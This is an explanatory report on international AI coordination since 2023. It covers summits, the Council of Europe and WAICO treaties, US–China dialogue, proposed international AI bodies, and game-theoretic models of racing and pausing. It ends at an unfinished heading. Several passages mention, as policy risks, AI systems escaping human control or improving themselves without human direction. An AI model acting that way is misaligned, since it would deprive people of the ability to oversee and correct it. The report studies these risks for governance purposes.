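# International coordination on AI since 2023: the proposals and how to judge them

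## What countries are trying to agree on, and the main events since 2023

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is governments' attempt to manage AI together through summit declarations, United Nations resolutions, treaties, shared technical standards and direct talks between rivals. In 2021 the members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a framework on AI, and the Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) traces the first General Assembly resolution on the safe use of AI to that text. Most of the activity has come since 2023, when the United Kingdom called the first global summit on AI safety. By December 2026 governments had held three more summits in that series, negotiated a European-led treaty on AI and human rights, and signed another treaty to found an AI organisation in Shanghai. No treaty in force limits how capable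 an AI system a country or company may build.

This is partly because the parties disagree about what the problem is. The Center on International Cooperation noted in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that governments and companies have reached no consensus on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them. A single communiqué often combines four problems that are easier to understand separately.

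### Four problems that one country cannot solve alone

Some AI risks cross borders. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, ordered an urgent investigation into an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry that pays benefits. The attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain can harden its own ministries, but it has little say over tools built and run abroad, and even less over "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify. One of them, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked in the top three of a leading index of models in August 2026, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). An agreement between countries to warn each other suits this problem. In September 2026 the United States and China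 agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel takes little effort and both sides gain from a fast warning, but a government embarrassed by an accident has a motive to stay silent.

Competition discourages caution, and here a warning channel does very little. Suppose that two countries must each choose between testing a powerful new system for six months and releasing it at once. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

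| What happens | Rank if the lead matters most | Rank if an untested system endangers its owner too |
|---|---|---|
| We release, the rival tests | 4 | 3 |
| Both test | 3 | 4 |
| Both release | 2 | 2 |
| We test, the rival releases | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, releasing at once is better whatever the rival does (4 against 3 if the rival tests, 2 against 1 if it releases). Both countries therefore release and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. A promise to test doesn't change those numbers, so an agreement has to include a way to see what the other side does and a penalty for breaking the deal. In the right-hand column, each country prefers to test as long as it expects the other to test too, so credible information about the other side may be enough. The example is simplified, since real governments are divided and face more than one rival. But much of the argument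 over whether the United States and China can restrain themselves is about which column describes them.

The evidence so far is mixed. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between the two statements, and there may be none, because the agreement is a narrow rule about launching military operations and does not affect the race to build better systems.

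Incompatible rules are a milder problem. A company that sells one AI system in many countries may have to test and document it differently in each. This can happen even under a single treaty. The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's record of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies, the EU said it would do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". A shared technical standard suits this problem. World Trade Organization rules already encourage members to base their product regulations on international standards, as the overview *Technical barriers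 to trade* explains. Once the large markets accept a common standard, it needs little enforcement, because products that depart from it are harder to sell. It works only where governments want roughly the same result but disagree about how to achieve it.

Finally, access to the technology is unequal. Many countries lack the chips, data centres and trained staff to build advanced AI or even to use it well. They need capacity building, meaning help with skills, infrastructure or institutions. China has outlined about 5,000 training opportunities through cooperation centres, and Chatham House counts all 29 original members of the new Shanghai organisation as countries of the Global South, including Russia, which is not usually given that label. Capacity-building agreements transfer money, training or equipment to countries that lack them, and observers can check whether this help is delivered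 without inspecting anyone's laboratories.

Fixing one problem can make another worse. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips to protect its lead, and in November 2026 it moved against the overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Such controls widen the gap in access to AI for the countries they cover. Open-weight models narrow that gap because anyone can download them, but this also means no government can recall them after release. Drafters who promise safety, open access and fair competition in the same paragraph have probably not yet decided which goals to prioritise when they conflict.

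### The vocabulary

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The systems that qualify keep changing, so a text that lists them by name goes out of date within months.

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI. People measure it in arithmetic operations or in chips. A training run that uses 10,000 chips for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds), with each chip performing 10^15 useful operations a second, takes roughly 8.6 × 10^25 operations. Counting operations measures a particular piece of work, whereas counting chips shows how much work their owner could do next. An inspector can in principle count chips before the work begins.

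A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or company that creates no legal obligation. A binding agreement creates obligations under international law for the states that consent to it. Whether a document is binding depends on what its parties intended, not on its title. States often call a document a "declaration" to signal that they intend no legal duty, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the British–Chinese Joint Declaration on Hong Kong of 1984 is a treaty. The test and both examples come from the glossary of treaty terms kept by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. A binding treaty can still require very little of its parties.

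States usually take on a binding agreement in stages:

- Signature is a state's formal approval of the text. Where the treaty calls for ratification, a signature does not yet bind the state to carry the treaty out. It does create a duty not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime, as the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains (the IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency).
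- Ratification is the later step by which a state that signed agrees to be bound. The interval gives the government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs.
- Entry into force is the moment when the treaty starts to bind, usually after a set number of ratifications. It then binds only the states that have consented.

The Council of Europe convention shows how long this can take. The organisation adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). By late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention enters into force about three months after five parties have ratified it, at least three of them Council of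 Europe members, according to alainberset.ch, the website of the organisation's secretary general. The EU is not a member state, so as of late October the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

The founding treaty of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the Shanghai body, is at a similar stage. Representatives of 29 countries signed it on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Brunei, Vietnam, Iran and several others signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). In November, Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China had become the first country to ratify the treaty. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*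 (2026).

At the UN, consensus means that members adopt a text without a vote. A single state can prevent consensus by asking for a vote, even if the other 192 agree, according to the UN's guide to its decisions. This gives every state some leverage over the wording. Kofi Annan, then secretary-general, complained in 2005 that the practice led the General Assembly to pass resolutions reflecting "the lowest common denominator", according to PBS's *What is the UN General Assembly and what does it do?* Assembly resolutions do not legally bind states, even when adopted by consensus, but the Better World Campaign credits them with political and moral weight because all 193 members have a vote.

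A technical standard is an agreed specification for how a product or process should work. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Trade law calls a mandatory specification a "technical regulation", and ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) warns that people often confuse the two. Governments can make a standard mandatory by writing it into law, so a document drafted by a committee of engineers can come to bind companies that had no part in drafting it.

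### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | China publishes its Global AI Governance Initiative |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit: 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU sign a declaration on AI safety |
| 21 March 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI, led by the US, by consensus |
| 14 May 2024 | US and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva |
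| 17 May 2024 | The Council of Europe adopts its AI convention |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit: 16 companies make voluntary safety commitments |
| 1 July 2024 | The General Assembly adopts a China-led resolution on AI capacity building |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit: the US and the UK decline to sign the final statement |
| 26 July 2025 | China issues a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposes a world AI organisation |
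| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
| February 2026 | India hosts the fourth summit in New Delhi |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies the Council of Europe convention |
| 16 July 2026 | Twenty-nine countries sign the WAICO treaty in Shanghai |
| 26 September 2026 | The US and China announce a channel for AI incidents after a summit in Washington |
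| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss human control of AI in Shenzhen |
| 30 November 2026 | The UK proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI for its G20 presidency in 2027 |

Only two of the texts in the table, the Council of Europe convention and the WAICO agreement, are treaties. The US–China entries belong to a process that restarted in May 2026, when the two presidents agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* It was to be their first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). By September it was called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the White House had promised that it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to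 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The emphasis has shifted several times, as the summit names partly show: "AI Safety" at Bletchley, "AI Action" in Paris and "AI Impact" in New Delhi. Bletchley focused on dangerous capabilities. Paris gave far more room to investment and economic opportunity, and New Delhi to development, which China had pressed at the UN since 2024 and then built into WAICO. In the autumn of 2026 the focus turned to human control. António Guterres, the outgoing UN secretary-general, had already used the phrase repeatedly, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, but now Washington, Beijing and London all used it within the same fortnight, with different meanings. Bessent meant a human decision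 before any major military action. Xi said more broadly that AI should always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and Chatham House reads "human control" in China's usage as control by Communist Party bodies. Burnham was worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. Governments could easily sign a text that contained only the shared phrase, and few actions would clearly violate it.

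### The decisions a drafter faces

Anyone who has to draft, join or judge an arrangement meets roughly the same decisions, and the early ones narrow the later ones.

1. What is it for? A body that shares warnings needs different powers and staff from one that restrains a race, sets standards or pays for training.
2. Who must take part? A limit on frontier AI means little without the few countries able to build it, while a capacity-building fund needs donors and recipients.
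3. Which forum? The main candidates are the summits, the G7 and G20, the General Assembly, WAICO and direct talks between Washington and Beijing. Each comes with its own membership and habits.
4. How binding should it be? A treaty can take years to enter into force. A voluntary commitment can start the next day, and its author can drop it as quickly.
5. What limits, if any, should the text set, and in what units? "Safe" and "under human control" need a measurable meaning before anyone can break them.
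6. How will the parties check compliance, answer a breach and let a member leave? If they have no means of checking a limit, they may have to go back and write a different one.

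## Choosing what an international AI body should do

How much cooperation an international AI body needs from governments depends largely on its purpose. A scientific panel can publish a report on AI risks even if some governments dislike it, but an inspector can enter a data centre only if the government that controls the site agrees.

Two surveys from 2023 cover most of what researchers have proposed. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed eight functions and grouped them into four possible bodies. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, in the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* (2023), sorted 49 proposals into seven models. The two lists overlap, and together they leave a drafter with about seven functions to choose from:

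| Function | What the body does | What it needs from states | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Convenes experts to assess AI's benefits and risks and publishes what they agree on | Nominees chosen for expertise; access to company data | Reports describe obsolete systems, or governments rewrite the findings |
| Setting standards | Writes minimum rules for testing, security and release | Regulators willing to adopt them | National laws ignore the standards |
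| Certifying countries' regulation | Audits whether a country has adequate AI rules and enforces them | Working regulators; large markets that penalise uncertified countries | Every applicant passes |
| Inspecting | Checks data centres, training runs or models against a rule | Entry to sites, records of chips | Inspectors see only what the host declares |
| Running joint research | Pools researchers, compute and models | Funding for many years; developers willing to share models | Staff work on models well behind the frontier |
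| Spreading access | Buys or builds AI systems, trains people, pays for infrastructure | Donors; recipients able to use the help | Courses and licences go unused |
| Responding to emergencies | Receives incident reports, warns members, coordinates the response | Fast reports, including of a government's own mistakes | Members learn of incidents from the press |

Some of these functions come in weak and strong versions. Monitoring, for instance, can mean that states report on themselves, that auditors review a country's regulator, or that inspectors visit data centres. Ho and colleagues expected each step to be harder to agree on. To widen access, a body could negotiate bulk contracts with AI companies, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with drug makers, but countries also need electricity, trained staff and local firms that can put the systems to use.

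Emergency response has attracted few proposals, although it has good precedents. The Institute for Law & AI review cites the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring an international health emergency and a 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The main concern it raises is that a coordinated response may come too late once a dangerous system is already in use. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 covers only the warning part of emergency response, and only for those two countries.

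### The designs of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Their post, *Governance of superintelligence*, proposed an international authority that would inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards for any project above a threshold of capability or compute. It also suggested an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability may grow each year. Guterres soon backed the idea of an AI version of the IAEA, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Altman was still calling for a similar body at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, AFP reported in *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026).

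In the summer of 2023, Ho and colleagues, several of them employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four possible international institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, a governance organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a "collaborative" to widen access to AI, and a joint project on safety research. They acknowledged that the commission might fail to reach consensus if it sought broad political representation, and that the safety project might draw researchers away from the companies where they were most useful. Governments have since created a UN scientific panel and signed the WAICO treaty, which emphasises development, but they have not created a body with the power to inspect frontier developers.

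Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, offered the most detailed design. It works in four steps:

1. States set up an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
2. Each country passes laws to match. The authors suggest licences for frontier models, for the companies that train them and for large data centres.
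3. The organisation audits the country, not its companies. It checks that the rules exist and that the regulator can enforce them.
4. Certified countries refuse imports of products that contain AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to sell them chips.

The design is modeled on aviation regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state oversees its airlines but does not impose penalties itself. If a country falls short, the US aviation regulator can bar its airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues also suggested making the import ban a condition of certification. Enforcement would then be the default, and a government that wanted leniency would have to persuade the others to change the rules. They conceded that this version would be harder to launch and could unravel if one large market left. Their design keeps foreign inspectors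 out of frontier companies, which helps protect commercial secrets.

The plan has two problems. First, a country can keep out an airliner far more easily than an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, and the plan's authors acknowledged that software is harder to control than physical goods. Second, they made the plan conditional on states agreeing on minimum standards, and recent evidence on that is discouraging. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all the jurisdictions it studied address the same four functions in similar terms, but differ on nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define which general-purpose models their rules cover, fifteen use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself, together with a numerical threshold. Under these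 definitions, two countries could both pass an audit of their "frontier AI rules" while regulating different systems.

Other proposals would have governments do the research themselves. The label "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, covers quite different plans. Philipp Slusallek, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, wanted an open collaboration in which data and knowledge flow freely. LAION, an open-source research network, asked for a public facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Andrea Miotti proposed nearly the opposite, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches human cognitive abilities.) MAGIC would run the world's only advanced AI facility, share its breakthroughs only after showing that they were safe, and rely on a global ban on building systems above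 a compute threshold elsewhere. Because it would limit development as well as do research, it has the same requirements as any other limit on development.

Critics of centralised control argue that it would entrench today's leading companies and reward whoever stole a model. Altman made a related point in New Delhi, warning that centralising AI "in one company or country could lead to ruin", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman, At Delhi Summit, Shares One Thing He Agrees With Others*. A multinational laboratory would not be a single company or country, but it would still put the most powerful systems under one management.

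Later work has mostly moved away from the single agency. The Institute for Law & AI review had already found most proposals vague about how the new institution would work. By March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. Haydn Belfield's design, which Ansari (2026) summarises in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, divides the work among four arrangements: domestic rules tied to compute, an inspection agency, a treaty on chips, and a US-led partnership to build frontier AI. Dividing the work lets each part start when it is ready. It also lets governments join the parts that benefit them and stay out of the inspection agency.

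### Testing the comparisons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress how poorly the model fits. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows what will not work. Drafters can assess the other bodies they often cite in the same way, by finding the condition that made each one succeed and checking whether AI meets it.

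**The IAEA** depends on the great powers' shared interest in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues thought this made the agency much easier to govern. The interest took time to form. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international authority. One of the studies Hatz reviewed concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The study also concludes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

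The situation with AI looks more like that of 1946 in this respect. Bessent has described the American lead as the best defence against Chinese models, which is hard to reconcile with an agency that treats both countries alike. The great powers do share a narrower interest, which Trager and colleagues mention only in a footnote. None of them wants small groups to gain the means to threaten it, for example through open models. An agency that dealt only with that danger would have a better chance of succeeding than one that tried to settle the race.

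Inspectors also need something to count. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, and the nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which a small number of firms make. But chips emit no radiation, and once someone copies a trained model, it can run far from the chips that produced it. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI through hardware. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, but the tools a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters on the chips, are among the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. Nuclear inspection also took decades to develop. The IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, and gained its stronger inspection powers only in 1997.

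The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had a mature science to summarise. Almost two decades of international assessments came before it, and a recent report drew on 14,000 papers. Governments approve its key summaries line by line, but scientists can reject any change that contradicts the underlying report. That safeguard works only if the underlying report is solid, and the evidence on AI is only partly solid. Researchers can test models that are already on the market, but companies hold much of the data on how people use them, and experts disagree about what future systems will do. A panel on AI can therefore describe present capabilities with some authority, but it will struggle to settle the arguments about future risk, which are the ones that divide governments. It also has to publish faster than a climate panel. One early proposal suggested a full assessment every three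 years, with quick reports on special topics in between, but a three-year cycle now looks far too slow.

CERN succeeded because its members wanted machines that none of them could easily afford alone, and because they lost little by publishing their findings. Neither condition holds for frontier AI, where private companies already own the equipment and the results have commercial and military value. Safety research comes closer to meeting these conditions, since everyone gains when a method for testing models improves. Ho and colleagues noted that some of this work, such as designing tests for dangerous capabilities, requires only the ability to send queries to a model. Studying a model's inner workings requires its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), which companies have good reasons not to hand over. A joint laboratory could therefore start with research that needs only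 queries, without first persuading companies to share their weights, which would be the hardest concession to win.

**The Montreal Protocol** of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Ho and colleagues cite it only for its scientific panel, but the rest of the treaty is more instructive. A fairly small number of firms made the chemicals, and substitutes were becoming available, so countries could give up the chemicals and keep their refrigerators. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a later fund helped poorer members comply. Countries could similarly restrict trade in advanced chips, which few firms can make, but AI has no equivalent of the substitutes. A model that helps a chemist design a drug may also help someone design a poison, and nobody can yet reliably remove the second ability while keeping the first. A ban modelled on Montreal would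 need to target a use or type of system that countries could give up without losing much.

### Agreements limited to one domain

If states cannot reach a general bargain, they could cooperate in one field at a time. Turobov, Coyle and Harding argued for this in early 2025 in *Moving beyond competition*, a University of Cambridge policy paper based on 714 documents that four international organisations published between 2016 and March 2024. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, published 363 of them, NATO 145, the World Trade Organization 143 and the UN 63. The researchers used ChatGPT to help identify themes, reviewed the results by hand, and then mapped the themes as a network to see which ones several organisations shared.

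They found that the four organisations' approaches complemented each other more than they conflicted, and picked out the environment, healthcare, education, agriculture and cybersecurity as fields for cooperation. Countries could work through organisations that already have staff and procedures, without first agreeing on broad principles. They could keep control of sensitive technology and later try whatever worked in harder fields.

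The political argument is sensible, but the documents give it weaker support than their number suggests. The OECD and NATO produced 508 of the 714 documents, and China belongs to neither. Organisations can also discuss the same theme without wanting the same thing. In the section on cybersecurity, Turobov and colleagues cite NATO's decision that a cyberattack can trigger its mutual-defence clause. That decision is a warning to potential attackers, including some states that any global agreement would need. In the section on the environment, they cite an OECD finding that AI improved trucking companies' fuel efficiency by 15%, a saving that companies can make without a treaty.

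Single-domain agreements suit the problems of unequal access and incompatible rules. An agreement on medical AI, for example, could set common rules for patient data and pay for hospitals in poorer countries to use the tools. It would do little about the race to build frontier systems, because a hospital and an army may use the same general-purpose model. A drafter can test any such proposal by asking what the agreement would lead each party to do that the party would not do anyway.

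### When functions conflict

The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and polices it. Many people who want an AI agency would like it to combine the same roles, because advanced countries can offer others access to the technology in return for accepting inspection. Ho and colleagues suggested that their proposed body for widening access to AI offer membership to countries that agree to stricter regulation.

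If the agency judges its success by how many countries it equips, its managers have a motive to overlook breaches by recipients once the agreement is signed. Punishing a breach means cutting off aid, which damages the agency's programme and hurts people who did nothing wrong. The aid itself may also be dangerous. Ho and colleagues doubted that anyone could spread the benefits of powerful general-purpose systems widely without spreading dangerous abilities too. Inspections can also leak knowledge. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets.

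Other combinations cause quieter problems:

- **Helping and certifying.** Under Trager and colleagues' plan, the new organisation would monitor companies for small states that lack a regulator, and then decide whether those same states deserve a certificate. It would be marking its own work. Forestry has a remedy: more than forty bodies certify timber under the Forest Stewardship Council's standards, and a separate organisation oversees the certifiers.
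- **Receiving warnings and punishing breaches.** A government that reports an accident to its inspector may be reporting evidence against itself. It will report sooner to an office that has no power to penalise it.
- **Assessing risks and triggering rules.** If a scientific finding automatically brings a restriction into force, governments will fight over the finding. The IPCC avoids some of this by declining to recommend policies.
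- **Building frontier AI and banning rivals.** MAGIC would have no outside competitor with comparable systems, so few people would be equipped to check its safety claims.

Some functions belong together. A body that writes standards learns from helping countries apply them, and Ho and colleagues thought that a scientific commission and a safety research project made an obvious pair. If a political deal requires one treaty to cover both promoting AI and policing it, the drafters can at least give the inspectors their own budget and let them publish findings without approval from the managers who run the aid. Holding back an inspection report until a funding round has closed would be an early sign that the separation has failed.

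## Choosing which countries must take part

Every extra member makes an agreement harder to write, but a country left outside may be able to undo it. How much an absence matters depends on the agreement's purpose. A training fund can work without one rich donor, but a limit on frontier AI needs both the United States and China. Drafters have four broad options: a deal among the leading AI powers, a coalition of like-minded states, a coalition of middle powers (countries with some influence in AI but without a frontier industry comparable to the leaders'), or membership open to every state.

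### When two rivals can hold back

Suppose that two countries each choose to restrain themselves or to race. If both restrain, each gets 3. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each gets 1. Now add a catastrophe, such as losing control of a powerful system, that costs both countries L. It happens with probability p if one of them races and q if both do. Our expected payoffs are then:

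| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain | 3 | −pL |
| We race | 4 − pL | 1 − qL |

Mutual restraint holds if neither country gains by breaking away from it. That requires 3 to be more than 4 − pL, so pL must exceed 1. Mutual racing holds if neither country gains by stopping alone. That requires 1 − qL to be more than −pL, so (q − p)L must be below 1. With L = 10, two sets of probabilities give quite different games:

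| Outcome for us | p = 0.05, q = 0.10 | p = 0.15, q = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| We race, rival restrains | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0 | −1 |
| We restrain, rival races | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets a higher payoff by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0, although each would get 3 if both held back. In the right-hand column, a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back (3 against 2.5) and to race if its rival races (−1 against −1.5). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one results depends on whether the countries trust each other. Guessing wrong about the rival lowers a country's payoff by 0.5 in either case, so a country should hold back if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same.

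This assumes that the two governments agree about the danger. If one believes the figures in the middle column and the other believes those in the right-hand column, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second, expecting this, will race too. With the higher probabilities and L raised to 30, (q − p)L is 1.5, and each country would do better to stop even if its rival carried on.

### What the published models add

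Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the first well-known model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Their teams trade safety for speed, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Disaster tends to be more likely when there are more teams and when teams know a lot about their rivals' progress, according to the summary in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). The finding about information does not necessarily count against arms control, which depends on such knowledge, because the teams in the model cannot sign an agreement. They can use the information only to decide how fast to go, whereas parties to a treaty could use it to catch a breach.

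Later models consider different factors. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's 2022 model, as Hatz describes it, combines the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty and first-mover advantage of a patent race. By Roussel and colleagues' account, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also found that close races are dangerous and that a smaller prize for the winner makes caution easier. A 2026 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon adds the returns that countries earn before AGI arrives and their beliefs about when it will arrive. Those returns matter to a drafter because countries give them up in every year of a pause, even if nobody ever builds AGI.

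Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. On those assumptions, they argue, the race itself threatens survival. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack the data centres first. Losing control of a system that can defeat armies would be catastrophic. Even a controlled system would give a few people the means to overpower their own democracy. Both countries should therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning the race. The paper's illustrative payoffs assume this preference, with 10 for each country under mutual restraint and only 2 for racing alone, so each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

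This is a good reply to someone who accepts both assumptions. It is less persuasive to a government that expects AI to bring gradual gains, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the dominant view in Washington favoured a general technological lead over a race to superintelligence. Restraint is also fragile, as one of their own examples shows. If American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they stop, they will go ahead.

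Roussel and colleagues estimate how much two rivals must fear a catastrophe for a mutual pause to be stable. In their model, a country that pauses runs no risk, while one that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. If the winner takes everything, the technology is fairly predictable and the rivals are evenly matched, a mutual pause becomes stable once the catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Racing together also remains stable until that ratio reaches about 8.9, so over a wide range the outcome depends on trust. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the threshold for a stable pause drops to about 0.8.

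The paper emphasises the temptation to race when rivals are nearly level, but its formulas also imply that a lead can make a mutual pause harder to keep. If one country has an 80% chance of winning, the threshold rises from 1.6 to about 3.1, because the country that is behind has more to gain from cutting corners. People behaved somewhat like this in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Experiments with volunteers are weak evidence of what governments will do, but the result is a reason to doubt that a country can secure restraint by getting further ahead.

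All these models are heavily simplified. Roussel and colleagues list most of the simplifications in theirs: two states make a single choice, domestic politics plays no part, both sides face the same known cost, and the loser never goes on to build its own system. They expect more players to make a pause harder to achieve. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control includes President Biden's 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

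### A deal among the leading powers

The reasons for starting with the United States and China are mostly practical. Two countries can agree on a text sooner than 190 can, and these two have most of the computing infrastructure and talent for frontier AI. Their racing would also do the most to make other countries race. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for AI incidents without needing any other country's consent.

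Such a deal fails if a third country catches up while the two hold back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Several of the programmes were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few had nearly as much money as today's leading companies, so the danger is some way off, but it grows if the two countries hold back for years. Companies can also move faster than countries, since a developer that faces a limit at home could rent a data centre in a state that never signed.

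The early signs would be large training runs in third countries and strong new models from developers there. Drafters can prepare by opening the treaty to later members and getting the states that host large data centres to join early. The two powers might also refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stay out, although those countries will then say, with some reason, that the two powers are protecting their position.

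### A coalition of like-minded states

Allies can begin without waiting for a rival, and they usually trust each other's regulators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, proposed roughly this order, with allies before rivals. Each frontier company would first give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to bring in authoritarian ones. He said the steps could overlap.

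However, a coalition can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Two months earlier, he had argued that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, the coalition would use up its lead before gaining that much time, unless it also slowed China down. He does want to keep export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But such controls also push China further behind, the position in which both the formulas and the experiment predict more risk-taking.

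Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the coalition would need far more time than it has. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that democracies must not let authoritarian states build the technology first. Much of this disagreement is about how long it takes to learn to build such systems safely. A coalition of democracies might manage alone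 if it takes a year, but China would have to take part if it takes ten.

A coalition in trouble would probably start granting exemptions, and its members would justify them by pointing to the latest Chinese model.

### How much one company's pause achieves

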